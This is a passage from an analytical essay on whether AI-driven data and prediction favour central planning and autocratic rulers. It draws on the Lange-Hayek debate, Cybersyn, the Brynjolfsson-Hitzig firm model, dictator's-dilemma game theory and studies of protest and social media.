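Lange's board could have found the same price, though. It would announce a price of 10, receive orders for 100 tonnes, raise the price and stop at 15, also without hearing of the sawmill. The example is therefore a stronger objection to a planner who hands out quantities than to Lange's. Hayek's remaining objections to Lange concern detail, speed and motive. A real board would need a separate price for each grade of tin in each town and would have to revise them all as conditions changed. The toy maker looked for a sawmill because she keeps the money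 she saves. A state manager would look for one only if his superiors rewarded him for it, and they would first have to find out that he could have done better.

### Computers in the Soviet Union and Chile

In *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967, Lange wrote that his answer to Hayek and Robbins would now be "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He saw the market as a computing device from before the electronic age, one that worked slowly and caused booms and slumps before it reached a solution. But he still saw a role for shops, because he thought some economic problems were too complex for any computer and planners would have to check their forecasts against what people actually bought. He thought the case for computers was strongest in long-term investment, because the investment itself changes future conditions, which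 makes today's prices a poor guide.

Soviet scientists were already working on such a system. From 1962 the mathematician Viktor Glushkov, who directed a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, designed a national network called OGAS. It would have linked computer centres in factories and ministries to the planners in Moscow, so that they could follow stocks and output as they changed instead of waiting for paper reports. In 1970 the Politburo declined to fund the full network and let the ministries build their own computer systems, many of which could not exchange data. The historian Benjamin Peters blames rivalry between ministries over who would control the network. Factory managers also had reason to dislike it, because many hid spare capacity and hoarded materials to be sure of meeting their targets, and accurate data would have exposed them.

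Chile's Project Cybersyn had the more modest aim of helping Salvador Allende's government manage the many large firms it had taken over after 1970 and was struggling to run. The British management consultant Stafford Beer designed a system in which factories sent production figures by telex to a computer in Santiago. A program checked the figures for unusual changes and alerted the factory first. Higher officials were to hear of a problem only if the factory failed to fix it in time.

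Cybersyn's main job was to spot trouble, not to calculate how much of everything Chile should produce, although Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine* presents it as the successor to Lange's idea. Drawing on Eden Medina's history of the project, *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) describes it as a feedback system that left decisions to people. During a truck owners' strike in October 1972, the government used the telex network to keep supplies moving. Cybersyn was still incomplete when General Augusto Pinochet's coup ended Allende's government in September 1973.

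Both projects ended for political reasons before they could show whether a computer could plan an economy. The Soviet case shows that officials and managers inside a state may not want central planners to know more.

### Machine learning and larger organizations

Interest in the debate revived when machine learning began to extract patterns from records that no official could read in full. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025), contains the most developed argument. It formalizes Andrew Ng's remark that data now flow quickly to the centre. Their slides from a September 2025 workshop list Hitzig's affiliation as OpenAI, whose products would do much of the centralizing. But the chapter treats centralization as a danger for democracy as well as a gain in efficiency.

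Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's central example is a café chain. The headquarters can coordinate menus, supplies and prices across the cafés, but each local manager knows her neighbourhood's tastes. No contract can specify in advance everything she ought to learn and do, so her effort depends on what she would have left if she and the headquarters stopped working together. She would keep the benefit of what she has learned if she owned the café, but if the headquarters owned it, her knowledge would be worth little without the ovens. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that she should own the café as long as only she can hold that knowledge, which is Hayek's conclusion applied to a firm.

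AI may change this by recording what the manager knows. Sales data, camera footage and transcripts can reveal which customers like peppermint ice cream, so the headquarters can own the café and also have the knowledge. Ownership then depends on two quantities. The coordination multiplier λ is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when the headquarters directs all the cafés together. Local autonomy α is the share of her ordinary productivity that she could achieve by running her own café alone.

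In the simplest case there are two managers and a headquarters, and each receives its average contribution over the six possible orders in which the three could join the business. A manager joins after the headquarters but before the other manager in one order out of six. In three of the six she joins before the headquarters and can produce only on her own. Leaving out a part that is the same in both arrangements, her reward for extra effort is proportional to λ/6 if the headquarters owns everything and to 1/6 + α/2 if she owns her café. Multiplying both by six gives the condition under which central ownership is better:

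λ > 1 + 3α

By this test, if a manager could achieve a fifth of her ordinary productivity alone, central ownership would be justified only if coordination made her effort more than 60 percent more productive. Central ownership can sometimes be better even when this condition isn't met, because the headquarters always has stronger incentives when it owns more.

A headquarters that can keep track of only K of its N cafés needs a larger gain from coordination, and the condition becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With 100 cafés and α still at a fifth, λ must exceed about 4.8 if headquarters can follow 25 cafés, but only about 1.2 if AI lets it follow all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, even if large firms gain no advantage from having more data.

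They find early signs of this in retailing. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields had a program at headquarters that prescribed when each shop should mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The combined share of the four largest American retailers rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Firms that spend more on information technology have also grown larger, mostly in sales rather than in staff.

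Nearly all of this happened before language models existed, and cheap imports or lenient merger rules may explain part of it. The retail cases do show that firms take decisions away from local managers when they can see sales as they happen and the goods are standardized. They are weaker evidence about a national economy. Walmart plans using prices it did not set, because its suppliers could sell to others, whereas the state Mises described owns the suppliers too. Hayek called monopoly a halfway house between competition and central planning, and a large retailer with rivals is closer to competition than a monopoly is.

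### What a centre cannot easily record

Avi Goldfarb's published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that much of a franchise's unwritten knowledge is held at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the local manager often follows a manual. An AI that captures marketing skill could let the café owner leave the chain. Goldfarb also cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on innovation tasks. His other evidence is online platforms where small sellers use shared tools for payments and delivery but make their own business decisions.

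Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can also flow outward, but argue that headquarters still has the advantage where the cafés gain a lot from acting together, because a well-informed café owner cannot coordinate the others. The disagreement is about how often such gains are large, and whether small firms can get AI as good as large firms have. Goldfarb expects wide access as long as several developers compete. Rock and Talamàs and a co-author treat the future structure of firms as an open question.

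Recording knowledge also takes work. *Context Engineering*, by cpwalker, a pseudonymous writer who builds AI tools for legal work, describes a start-up that accepted risky contract terms for three years in order to grow. An AI that learned from the whole archive would treat those terms as the company's standard. Someone who remembers why the company accepted them has to decide which contracts the AI should ignore. In the chapter's model, knowledge is either locked in a manager's head or fully available to headquarters, and moving it takes no effort. If moving it takes continual effort by people who know the business, the gains from centralization are smaller, especially for unusual decisions.

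People sometimes know relevant facts without realizing they are relevant. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, gives the example of a programmer who knows that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it. The programmer sees this as a technical compromise, not a privacy question, so the managers never hear of it. A language model that read all the company's code might well notice the problem, but someone would first have to ask it to look for threats to privacy, and Hayek's point was partly that nobody knows in advance which details will matter.

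People's wants are harder still to record, because they may not exist until there is something to choose. The economist James Buchanan argued that people in a market do not know what they will choose until they are choosing, so even an all-knowing designer could not work out the result beforehand. Lange himself had noticed part of the problem, remarking that the television industry created the demand for television sets. Buchanan's objection is too strong for everyday purchases, since a supermarket can predict next week's milk sales very well. It has more force for products that nobody has tried, such as the first wooden toys in the tin example, because past purchases contain little to learn from. A firm can at least put a new toy on sale and see whether people buy it, and it bears the loss if they do not.

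People also have reasons to mislead a planner. In a market, the toy maker must pay for any extra tin she asks for. If officials hand out tin according to stated need, she can exaggerate for free, as Soviet managers did. An AI planner could ignore what she says and predict her needs from what she does, which Ellis and Huang's experiment suggests is often the better guide. But once she learns that this year's use decides next year's allocation, she has a reason to use up tin she does not need.

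Lastly, conditions change after the data are collected. Hayek thought economic problems arise only because of change, since otherwise people could repeat last year's plan. Technology has clearly helped the centre here, because a headquarters that once waited weeks for reports can now follow sales by the minute. It helps less when an event leaves no digital trace, or when a model relies on expertise from training that has not been updated. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves expect local decisions to keep an advantage in turbulent periods.

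### A simulated contest between a planner and a market

Economists cannot run the same country twice, once with a planner and once with a market, so Fernández Salguero examined a computer program that does this for invented economies. Each has 150 sectors, ten regions, seven social groups and 140 firms. The planner calculates total output from the standard equation of input-output economics:

x = Ax + d

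Here x is the output of every sector, d is what final users want, and A records how much of each product the other sectors use up in making theirs. If a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, an order for 100 tonnes of steel requires 50 tonnes of coal on top of what households burn.

In the simulated market, firms adjust output and prices over ten rounds. A "meta-market" adds smoother prices and more hedging against shortages. The program then gives each system a loss score, where lower is better. The score combines eleven components, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption, violations of rights and price swings. The program repeats the scoring with 25 sets of weights, because people disagree about which components matter most.

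| System | Average loss, ten main economies | Average loss, five further economies | Unmet demand for essentials in a fuel shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central planner | 0.102 | 0.110 | 8% |
| Market | 0.307 | 0.313 | 78% |
| Meta-market | 0.268 | 0.270 | 67% |

The planner beat both markets in every economy. It still won when the program searched for the combination of bad data, corruption and disruption that would hurt it most, and again in 100 additional economies.

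Fernández Salguero warns that this does not show that planning is better in practice, and explains how the design favours the planner. The planner sees demand with an average error of only about 3 percent. It also receives the true table of which sectors supply which, every sector's capacity, and a summary of each region's "hidden" local information, the kind of knowledge Hayek said nobody could collect. The firms do not use the supply table and do not have to buy the materials they need.

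The market has other handicaps unrelated to knowledge. The program assigns firms to sectors at random and never lets them move, so in a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors have no firm. In a real market, firms would enter those sectors to meet the demand. The planner must also meet at least 94 percent of the demand for essential goods where capacity allows, while the markets have no reserves or rationing, which largely explains the result for the fuel shortage. The scoring compares the planner's total output with final demand, so coal that the steelworks would burn counts as coal for people's homes. The alternative to the planner also isn't really polycentric, which would mean many overlapping authorities with some independence from one another. Fernández Salguero suggests adding regional planners and sector councils in a later version.

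A separate test measured whether people would gain by exaggerating their needs. The program simulated 1,500 people who overstated their needs by 15 to 140 percent, and it fined those whose claims were too far from an independent estimate. It caught 91 percent, and lying left people worse off on average. But all 1,500 lied at once and were dividing a fixed total, so the average person could not have gained even without a fine. A fairer test would have one person lie while the rest told the truth. The fines also work only because the planner already has a good estimate of everyone's needs, and Hayek's side disputes that a planner can have one.

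The simulation does support Lange on arithmetic, since the program solved a simplified system of 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second. The system left out firms, changing technology and politics, but the speed of the solution makes the number of equations a weak objection to planning.

### Computing an allocation and having a reason to serve people

If better data and models overcame every objection about knowledge, the centre could compute an allocation that matched what people want, but it might have no reason to choose it. Lange's method does not require the board to stop at the price where tin orders match supply. The board could set aside 30 tonnes for the army first, or sell cheaply to factories whose directors have friends in the ministry. It could also use accurate predictions to work out how little each household would accept without protest. Fernández Salguero's program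 fixes the planner's violations of rights at zero, so it cannot represent any of this, and even the search for the worst case could never find a planner who mistreated people.

Markets do not serve everyone's wants either. The can maker can outbid the toy maker for tin only if his customers can pay enough, and a family with no money for canned food has no influence on the price of tin. But unlike a central planner, no single seller decides for everyone who gets tin, and a buyer who dislikes one seller's terms can go to another.

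A centre can do the computing without having much power. *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes where information is held from where the computation happens. In an election, voters hold the information and a central commission adds it up, but the commission cannot choose the winner, and parties and courts can challenge its count.

Walmart's headquarters has a reason to stock what its customers want as long as they can shop elsewhere. Its store managers are in a weaker position, because they have less to bargain with once their knowledge is in the company's database. The condition λ > 1 + 3α compares the total that the chain and its managers produce together and does not require them to share it equally. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that firms that grow large this way can spend more on lobbying, and that those running AI search and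 summaries can also influence what the public reads. They conclude that the political danger depends less on centralization than on whether anyone can hold the centre to account. Soviet consumers could not vote the planners out or buy from anyone else, and OGAS would have given the planners better data without changing that.

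## Rulers who cannot learn what people think: the dictator's dilemma

Soviet planners misjudged what people wanted for decades without losing power, but a ruler who misjudges how many people want him gone can lose power within days. He has trouble finding out, because people who fear him have good reason to praise him. Preference prediction might help him, since it estimates people's opinions without asking for them. Whether it would make him safer depends partly on who else can see the estimates.

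### Thresholds for protest

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) presents a formal theory of preference falsification. He assumes that people deciding which side to support in public care about their reputation and their integrity. Supporting a side brings rewards that grow with the number of people already on it, but pretending to hold a view one dislikes is unpleasant. People don't consider how their choice affects who governs, because one person's choice has almost no effect. Someone who detests the government therefore keeps quiet while the opposition looks small and speaks up once it looks large enough. The size at which they speak up is their threshold.

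*COU 4*, a University of Rochester classroom exercise based on a later version of the theory, reduces it to a rule that each person joins a protest if they expect enough people to take part. The table applies a similar rule to ten invented people, all of whom want a new government except J.

| Person | Joins once this many others are protesting | At first | After C's number falls to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
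| A | 0 | protests | protests |
| B | 1 | protests | protests |
| C | 3 | stays home | protests |
| D | 3 | stays home | protests |
| E | 4 | stays home | protests |
| F | 4 | stays home | protests |
| G | 5 | stays home | protests |
| H | 7 | stays home | protests |
| I | 8 | stays home | protests |
| J | never | stays home | stays home |

At first A goes out alone and B joins. C will join only if three others are protesting, so the protest stops at two people, and the police arrest both. Now suppose C's brother loses his job, and C becomes willing to join two others. C's arrival makes three protesters, which is enough for D. E and F follow, then G, H and I, until nine of the ten are in the street.

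Only C has changed, and not by much. A secret ballot would have shown nine people against the government both before and after. Even a ruler with perfect knowledge of private opinion would therefore know that he was in danger, but not whether anything would happen this week. To predict that, he would need to know each person's threshold and how many protesters each could see.

In one of Kuran's examples, open opposition can settle at either zero or 100 percent of the population, with a tipping point at 20 percent. If people come to expect that more than 20 percent will side with the opposition, it grows until everyone has joined, and if they expect less, it shrinks to nothing. Kuran notes that exposing how common preference falsification is could push expectations over the tipping point. A newspaper that printed a believable estimate of private opinion would expose it. In another of his examples,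 too few people dislike the government strongly enough for any news, however dramatic, to start a revolt.

His evidence is that revolutions have surprised nearly everyone. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. Early in 1917 Lenin said in a speech in Switzerland that people his age would die before the revolution came to Russia. Ayatollah Khomeini predicted the Shah's fall in public, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would manage to put out the fire. The revolutionaries' doubts are the more telling evidence, because flattery at court could explain why rulers were surprised but not why their opponents were. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) extends the argument to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of their governments misled one another, and even themselves,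 about the chances of a successful uprising.

Nobody measured thresholds before any of these revolutions, so the theory can be fitted to almost any uprising afterward. It is more useful for explaining why people failed to predict revolutions than for predicting them.

### Wintrobe's dilemma and Ceaușescu's last speech

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). He argued that the more people fear a ruler, the less they dare to say anything that might displease him, and so the less he knows about what they think. Wintrobe concluded that a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid.

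The usual example is Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania. According to Hall's *Theories of Collective Action and Revolution* (2000), Radio Free Europe counted 13 independent organizations in neighbouring Bulgaria in June 1989, all with publicly known leaders, but only two based in Romania, neither with publicly known leaders. In November the Communist Party congress re-elected Ceaușescu unanimously, although the Bulgarian party had just removed its own leader. Hall argues that the myth of total control discouraged citizens from protesting but also made officials complacent, so they were poorly prepared when protests broke out.

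That happened in mid-December in the city of Timișoara, after the authorities tried to evict a Hungarian pastor from his parish. A few days later Ceaușescu condemned the unrest from a balcony in Bucharest, before a crowd that party officials had hastily assembled. In 1968 tens of thousands of people had cheered him there for denouncing the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia. This time the crowd jeered, and the film of the speech shows his shock. He and his wife were executed four days later.

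The story fits Wintrobe's argument imperfectly. Ceaușescu already knew about Timișoara, and his regime did use force. More than 1,100 people died as it collapsed. *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* describes a popular uprising that a group of lower-ranking officials, retired generals and secret police officers used for their own plot. The army repressed the protests reluctantly until it concluded that the regime was finished. An accurate opinion poll might have stopped Ceaușescu from addressing the crowd from the balcony, but it would not have made his soldiers loyal.

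### A model of fear and force

Repression has a second effect that works against the one Wintrobe described, because a ruler with a large secret police can stop a revolt more easily. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, put both effects into one mathematical model. It has two players, a ruler and an opposition, and four quantities:

- p is the chance that the ruler is popular, as both players judge it at the start.
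- k is what a challenge costs the opposition, on a scale where holding power is worth 1.
- q is the chance that an unpopular ruler still sees a show of support. It rises with repression, because frightened people pretend.
- π is what the ruler has left, out of 1, after paying to mobilize his security forces. It also rises with repression, because a harsh regime already has the police on its payroll.

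In the game, the ruler and the opposition first see either a show of support or open discontent. If the ruler is popular, they always see support. The ruler then decides whether to mobilize, which here is preventive repression, since nobody has yet moved against him. The opposition sees his decision and chooses whether to challenge him. A challenge succeeds only if he is unpopular and has not mobilized.

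Open discontent leaves the ruler no difficult choice. Everyone knows that he is unpopular, so he mobilizes and the opposition stays home. After a show of support, both sides have to work out how far to believe it:

chance that he is really popular = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The opposition challenges if the chance that he is unpopular is greater than k. Rearranging this, it holds back only if

q ≤ k/(1 − k) × p/(1 − p)

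For example, with the invented values p = 0.5 and k = 0.3, the opposition holds back after a show of support only if q is at most 0.43.

If q is below 0.43, people are free enough that public support is usually informative. The opposition believes a show of support, and the ruler is then completely safe without mobilizing, even when the support is false.

Suppose instead that q is 0.6 and π is 0.5. The chance that a ruler who sees support is really popular is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.625. The opposition therefore sees a 37.5 percent chance that he is unpopular, which is above its 30 percent threshold, so it challenges. The ruler can mobilize and keep 0.5, but he does nothing because that gives him a 0.625 chance of survival. After a show of support, he falls 37.5 percent of the time. When discontent is open, he mobilizes in time, so he falls in 30 percent of all cases.

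At still higher levels of repression, say with q at 0.9 and π at 0.8, the dictator mobilizes whatever he sees, because he learns almost nothing from cheering crowds and force costs little. He never falls, but more than half the time when he mobilizes against a cheering crowd, he is popular and has wasted his money.

So Wintrobe's claim that a more feared ruler is less secure holds in only part of the range. When q passes 0.43, the ruler's chance of surviving after a show of support drops at once from 100 to 70 percent and then keeps falling. Once repression is harsh enough for him to mobilize every time, he is safe again. If he is likely enough to be popular from the start, this unsafe middle range does not exist. Gehlbach and colleagues also conclude that the dilemma comes largely from what the opposition believes. At q = 0.2 the ruler knows no more than the opposition does, but his ignorance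 does him no harm because his opponents act as if he is popular.

### If someone could predict the ruler's popularity

Suppose that the ruler in the middle case, with q at 0.6, has an AI system that tells only him whether he is popular. If he is, he does nothing, and any challenge fails. If he is not, neither always mobilizing nor never mobilizing is a stable strategy. If he always mobilized, the opposition would take the absence of troops as a sign that he was popular and would not challenge him, so he could save money by not mobilizing. If he never mobilized, the opposition would challenge him and he would fall.

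In the only stable outcome, both sides act unpredictably, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. An unpopular ruler mobilizes two times in seven. When the opposition sees no troops, it then thinks there is a 30 percent chance that he is unpopular, which leaves it indifferent between challenging and staying home. The opposition challenges half the time, which leaves an unpopular ruler indifferent between mobilizing and not. He now falls in 0.375 × 5/7 × 1/2, or about 13 percent, of the cases in which he sees support. His expected payoff, or average result on a scale where keeping power at no cost is 1, rises from 0.625 to 0.81.

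The same payoffs give results for other arrangements. The table covers only cases in which the ruler has seen a show of support.

| Who knows the ruler's true popularity | Milder regime (q = 0.2) | Harsher regime (q = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | never falls, payoff 1 | falls 37.5%, payoff 0.625 |
| The ruler alone | never falls, payoff 1 | falls 13%, payoff 0.81 |
| Everyone | never falls, payoff 0.92 | never falls, payoff 0.81 |
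| The opposition alone | falls 17%, payoff 0.83 | falls 37.5%, payoff 0.625 |

The ruler of the milder regime was safe because his opponents did not know when support for him was false. If a newspaper publishes an accurate estimate, he has to pay for troops whenever he is unpopular. If only the opposition has the estimate, it waits until he is unpopular and removes him. The table keeps π at 0.5 in both columns to make them comparable. In practice a milder regime would have a lower π, so a published estimate would cost its ruler more than the table shows.

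In the harsher regime, a public estimate helps the ruler as much as a secret one. He no longer has to keep his opponents uncertain, because they can see when he is popular, and he mobilizes whenever he is not. If only the opposition has the estimate, his risk of falling does not rise, because the opposition would have challenged him anyway. The estimate only keeps the opposition from challenging him when most people support him.

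Whether prediction strengthens the ruler therefore depends on who has the predictions and on how much people were pretending before. In this example, secret predictions never hurt the ruler, while public ones help the more feared ruler and hurt the less feared one. Contrary to intuition, publishing people's real opinions can strengthen a dictator, but this result depends heavily on the assumption that mobilization never fails.

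An online appendix to the published article gives the ruler a private signal of his popularity, which can be more or less accurate. If the signal is uninformative, the results match those of the main model. If it is informative, there are four ranges of repression instead of three, and mixed strategies appear at moderately low levels. The example above is the extreme case where the signal is always right.

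### Elections that a ruler can lose

A ruler can also influence what his opponents believe. In a model by Gehlbach and colleagues, a ruler holds an election that he manages but does not completely control. He can, for instance, choose which opposition candidates may run and which cities observers may visit. A popular ruler always wins, while an unpopular one wins with a probability he sets in advance by deciding how much to rig the election.

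If the ruler rigged the election completely, a victory would convince nobody. In the example with q at 0.6, the opposition holds back after a victory only if it is at least 70 percent sure that he is popular. To keep it that sure, he can rig his way to victory in at most 0.43 / 0.6, or about 71 percent, of the elections he would honestly lose. His payoff after a show of support rises to 0.625 / 0.7 = 0.89, compared with the 0.81 he got from knowing his own popularity. Winning an election he could have lost helps him prove his popularity to his opponents, which secret knowledge does not.

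A ruler who holds partly honest elections sometimes loses them, and the model assumes that he then cannot stay in power. Gehlbach and colleagues point to Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland and Augusto Pinochet in Chile, who both had to step down after losing votes they had arranged. Ceaușescu's elections offered only candidates from a single front, so his victories were not evidence of popular support. The model would also apply to other kinds of partly honest evidence, such as an AI-based opinion poll whose method outsiders could check well enough to believe the results. A government that ran the poll in secret would learn what people think, but could not use the results to convince others.

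Elections may also change how repressive a regime the ruler wants to build. In the next illustration, he chooses among three regimes before he knows whether anyone will cheer. The figures are his expected payoffs.

| Regime | Without elections | With managed elections |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (q = 0.43, π = 0.2) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Moderate (q = 0.6, π = 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Harsh (q = 0.9, π = 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

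If a weak state or foreign pressure prevents the ruler from building the harsh regime, elections lead to more repression. Without elections he does best with the mild regime, since the moderate one would expose him to a challenge, but with elections he chooses the moderate one. If he can build the harsh regime, elections lead to less repression, because he would choose the harsh regime without them and the moderate one with them. The *American Journal of Political Science* version of *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) emphasizes the first result in its abstract and calls the possibility of more repression paradoxical.

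### One parameter for information and force

*Calibrating the dictator's dilemma* (2026), a paper that an AI agent wrote and an AI editor reviewed and accepted, rederives all twelve of the article's formal results and finds them correct. It criticizes the assumption that a single number, the repressiveness of the regime, determines both q and π. Under this assumption, a ruler cannot get better at using force without getting worse at knowing what people think.

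That criticism matters more for AI than for elections. A government that buys software to infer opinions from people's messages is trying to repress harshly while knowing as much about what people think as a mild regime would, which the main model rules out. The appendix on private signals partly allows for this, because the quality of the ruler's intelligence there does not depend on repression alone. *Calibrating the dictator's dilemma* suggests using separate parameters for information and force but does not work out the result, beyond reporting one rough model in which elections always led to more repression. One example is weak evidence, but it suggests that the difference between the two results in the table may depend on the assumption that information is tied to force.

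According to the paper, the single number is more reasonable where one agency both watches and punishes people, as Russia's FSB does. The paper gives the East German Stasi as an example of the opposite, which is odd because the Stasi both spied on students and had them thrown out of university. It is more convincing when it notes that nobody has estimated q, π or the thresholds between the ranges for any real country. The model shows what a ruler's ignorance could lead to, but it cannot predict whether a particular government would become more repressive if it held elections or bought better software.

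### Rulers who rely on persuasion

Many recent autocrats try to be liked more than feared, an approach Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman call informational autocracy. The ruler keeps power by convincing most people that he governs well, and he uses violence sparingly because open violence would undermine that impression. Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore was an early example, and they also include Vladimir Putin's Russia, Hugo Chávez's Venezuela and Alberto Fujimori's Peru. Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, paid television stations million-dollar bribes to slant their coverage.

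Guriev and Treisman explain the change mainly by the spread of higher education, which makes crude repression a poor way to control people. Foreign ties, the human rights movement and new communication technology also made visible violence more damaging to rulers. The technology lets opponents coordinate, but it also gives rulers new means of surveillance and propaganda.

An informational autocrat resembles the model's ruler at q = 0.2, who is safe because his opponents believe the support they see is real. Predictions of what will persuade people are more useful to him than to a feared ruler, and he also has more to lose if someone publishes an accurate estimate of what people think.

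Economists disagree about whether persuasion replaces violence or goes with it. Guriev and Treisman treat the two largely as alternatives. Gitmez and Sonin (2023), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, argue that each makes the other more effective. Harsher punishment of opponents makes propaganda work better because, once a regime has jailed or driven out the most sceptical citizens, those who remain are easier to convince. Gitmez and Sonin also show that if citizens choose which sources to listen to, a dictator cannot do better than sending everyone the same public message. If that holds outside their model, AI that writes a different message for each citizen may add less to a dictator's power than its makers hope, at least while people can still choose whether to listen to it.

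An earlier version of the Gehlbach model gave information control an even larger role. In *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, Gehlbach and Luo (2022) found that the dilemma disappears if the ruler can adjust punishments finely enough to produce exactly the self-censorship he wants. They consider that degree of control unusual, but think propaganda makes up for much of the control that rulers lack.

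### What the model leaves out

In the 2024 model, the ruler's popularity is fixed, so one who learns that people hate him can only mobilize his troops or risk not doing so. A real ruler could also cut the price of bread, dismiss an unpopular minister or drop the sale of a park. Accurate prediction would make such co-optation easier and might leave citizens somewhat better off without giving them any more power. The model's ruler also has to mobilize against everyone or no one, whereas in models of preventive repression a government can act early against the people it considers most dangerous.

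Ceaușescu's fall most plainly contradicts the model's assumption that mobilization always succeeds. Soldiers and police want payment for taking risks, and they want more when the threat to the regime is greater, so a ruler may be unable to afford them when he needs them most. In the harsher regime, a public estimate of the ruler's popularity helps him only because his troops obey. If soldiers read it and conclude that the regime is finished, it could bring him down. Amodei fears machines that carry out orders without balking, which in the model's terms is a fear that mobilization really would succeed every time.

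In the example, the ruler also has a predictor that is never wrong. Fear may prevent anyone from building one, because people who censor themselves leave less for an AI to learn from, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

The model's largest omission is coordination within the opposition, which it treats as a single player that never has to recruit anyone or wonder who else will turn up. In the ten-person table, that problem alone kept seven of the nine people who wanted a new government at home. In the model, prediction only helps the opposition choose when to strike. It could also show real opponents how many others share their view and which neighbours or colleagues are likely to join them. Gehlbach and colleagues mention the political scientist Susanne Lohmann's argument that East Germans understood how widespread discontent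 was only after people had demonstrated. With a believable estimate, they could have learned this earlier and at less risk to the first demonstrators.

Revolutionary groups have sometimes used violence for this purpose. In the model in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita 2010), a small vanguard attacks the government partly to change what ordinary people believe about how many others oppose it. A published prediction might change those beliefs without anyone being hurt, but people would have to trust it, and a government could publish flattering predictions of its own. People may also know that others are unhappy without knowing whether they will join a protest. If C reads that nine people in ten want a new government, C may still stay home, reasoning that the others have felt this way for years without acting. An estimate of how many people would join a protest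 of a given size would be more useful to both C and the secret police.

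## The internet, dissent and preventive repression, 1990 to 2021

In the ten-person example, most of the people who want a new government stay home because too few others are protesting. Mobile phones, email and social networks can help these people find one another and agree on a time and place, but they can also help the police find them first.

### "Liberation technology" and its critics

George Shultz, the US secretary of state, argued in the mid-1980s that rulers who wanted economic growth would have to let in communication technology that could also help their opponents. Political scientists sometimes call this a dictator's dilemma too, though it differs from the one Wintrobe described. In 2000 President Bill Clinton compared China's attempts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall. Phones and the internet are cheap and let many people talk to many others without a broadcaster,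 so they might support political activity where a government blocks the usual kinds. The best-known name for this hope comes from the political scientist Larry Diamond's 2010 article "Liberation Technology".

In early 2011, protesters drove out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, and activists in both countries used social media to organize. The Arab Spring seemed to prove the optimists right. Evgeny Morozov warned in *The Net Delusion* (2011) that governments could use the same networks for surveillance and propaganda. Malcolm Gladwell had argued in the *New Yorker* that risky protest depends on close personal ties, which online activism does little to build.

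Early research on the Arab Spring could not establish whether social media caused protests. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, review two studies that found that Twitter messages came before protests in the region. But people who have already decided to protest may well tweet about it first, so this order does not show that Twitter caused anyone to protest. To test for an effect, researchers needed to study places that got the technology for reasons unrelated to politics.

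### Mobile phones in Africa

*Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) combines maps of mobile phone coverage across Africa from 1998 to 2012 with records of protest locations. Most of the phones were basic ones for calls and text messages. Cities tend to get coverage early and also have more protests, so Manacorda and Tesei used lightning as an instrumental variable, because it damages phone equipment and slows the spread of coverage.

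Phone coverage increased protest only when the economy was doing badly. When growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 percent more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none, depending on the protest data used. *Liberation Technology*, a summary of the work by the same two economists in Microeconomic Insights, reports that the effect was larger in undemocratic countries and where the state controlled the traditional media.

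Much of the protest data came from news reports, and phones could make protests easier to report without making them more likely to happen. This explanation is less likely because surveys of Africans about their own participation in protests gave similar results. Lightning also had no relation to protest before mobile phones arrived. The survey results suggest that about half of the effect came from people learning more and half from people coordinating better.

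### A social network in Russia

In December 2011, reports of fraud in Russia's parliamentary election spread online while most traditional media ignored them. Protests followed in many cities the next weekend. Enikolopov and colleagues studied whether VK, the dominant Russian social network, made the protests more likely.

Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and invited students there to apply for accounts. The students brought in friends and relatives from their home towns. Towns that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years therefore got VK earlier, and they still had more users in 2011. Enikolopov and colleagues used the number of these students from each town as an instrumental variable for VK use. They also controlled for the number of slightly older and younger students from each town, because those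 numbers reflect the town's general ties to the university.

In the 625 cities studied, a 10 percent increase in VK users raised the chance of a protest, which averaged 13 percent, by about 4.6 percentage points. It also raised the number of protesters by 19 percent. Still, only about 0.4 percent of residents turned out in cities that had a protest, and an extra 1,000 VK users brought out about 50 more protesters. The number of VK users in 2011 did not predict which cities had protested before VK existed.

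Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that VK mainly helped already unhappy people coordinate. It does not seem to have turned people against the government. Cities with more users voted more heavily for the ruling party and its presidential candidates, and their residents were less likely to say, weeks before the election, that they were ready to protest. Among larger cities, those where users were split between VK and Facebook had smaller protests, although people discussed the fraud on both networks. VK use was also unrelated to protest until about a quarter of a city's population had joined, which resembles Kuran's tipping point, but this evidence is weaker because the graph that shows it does not correct for other differences between cities.

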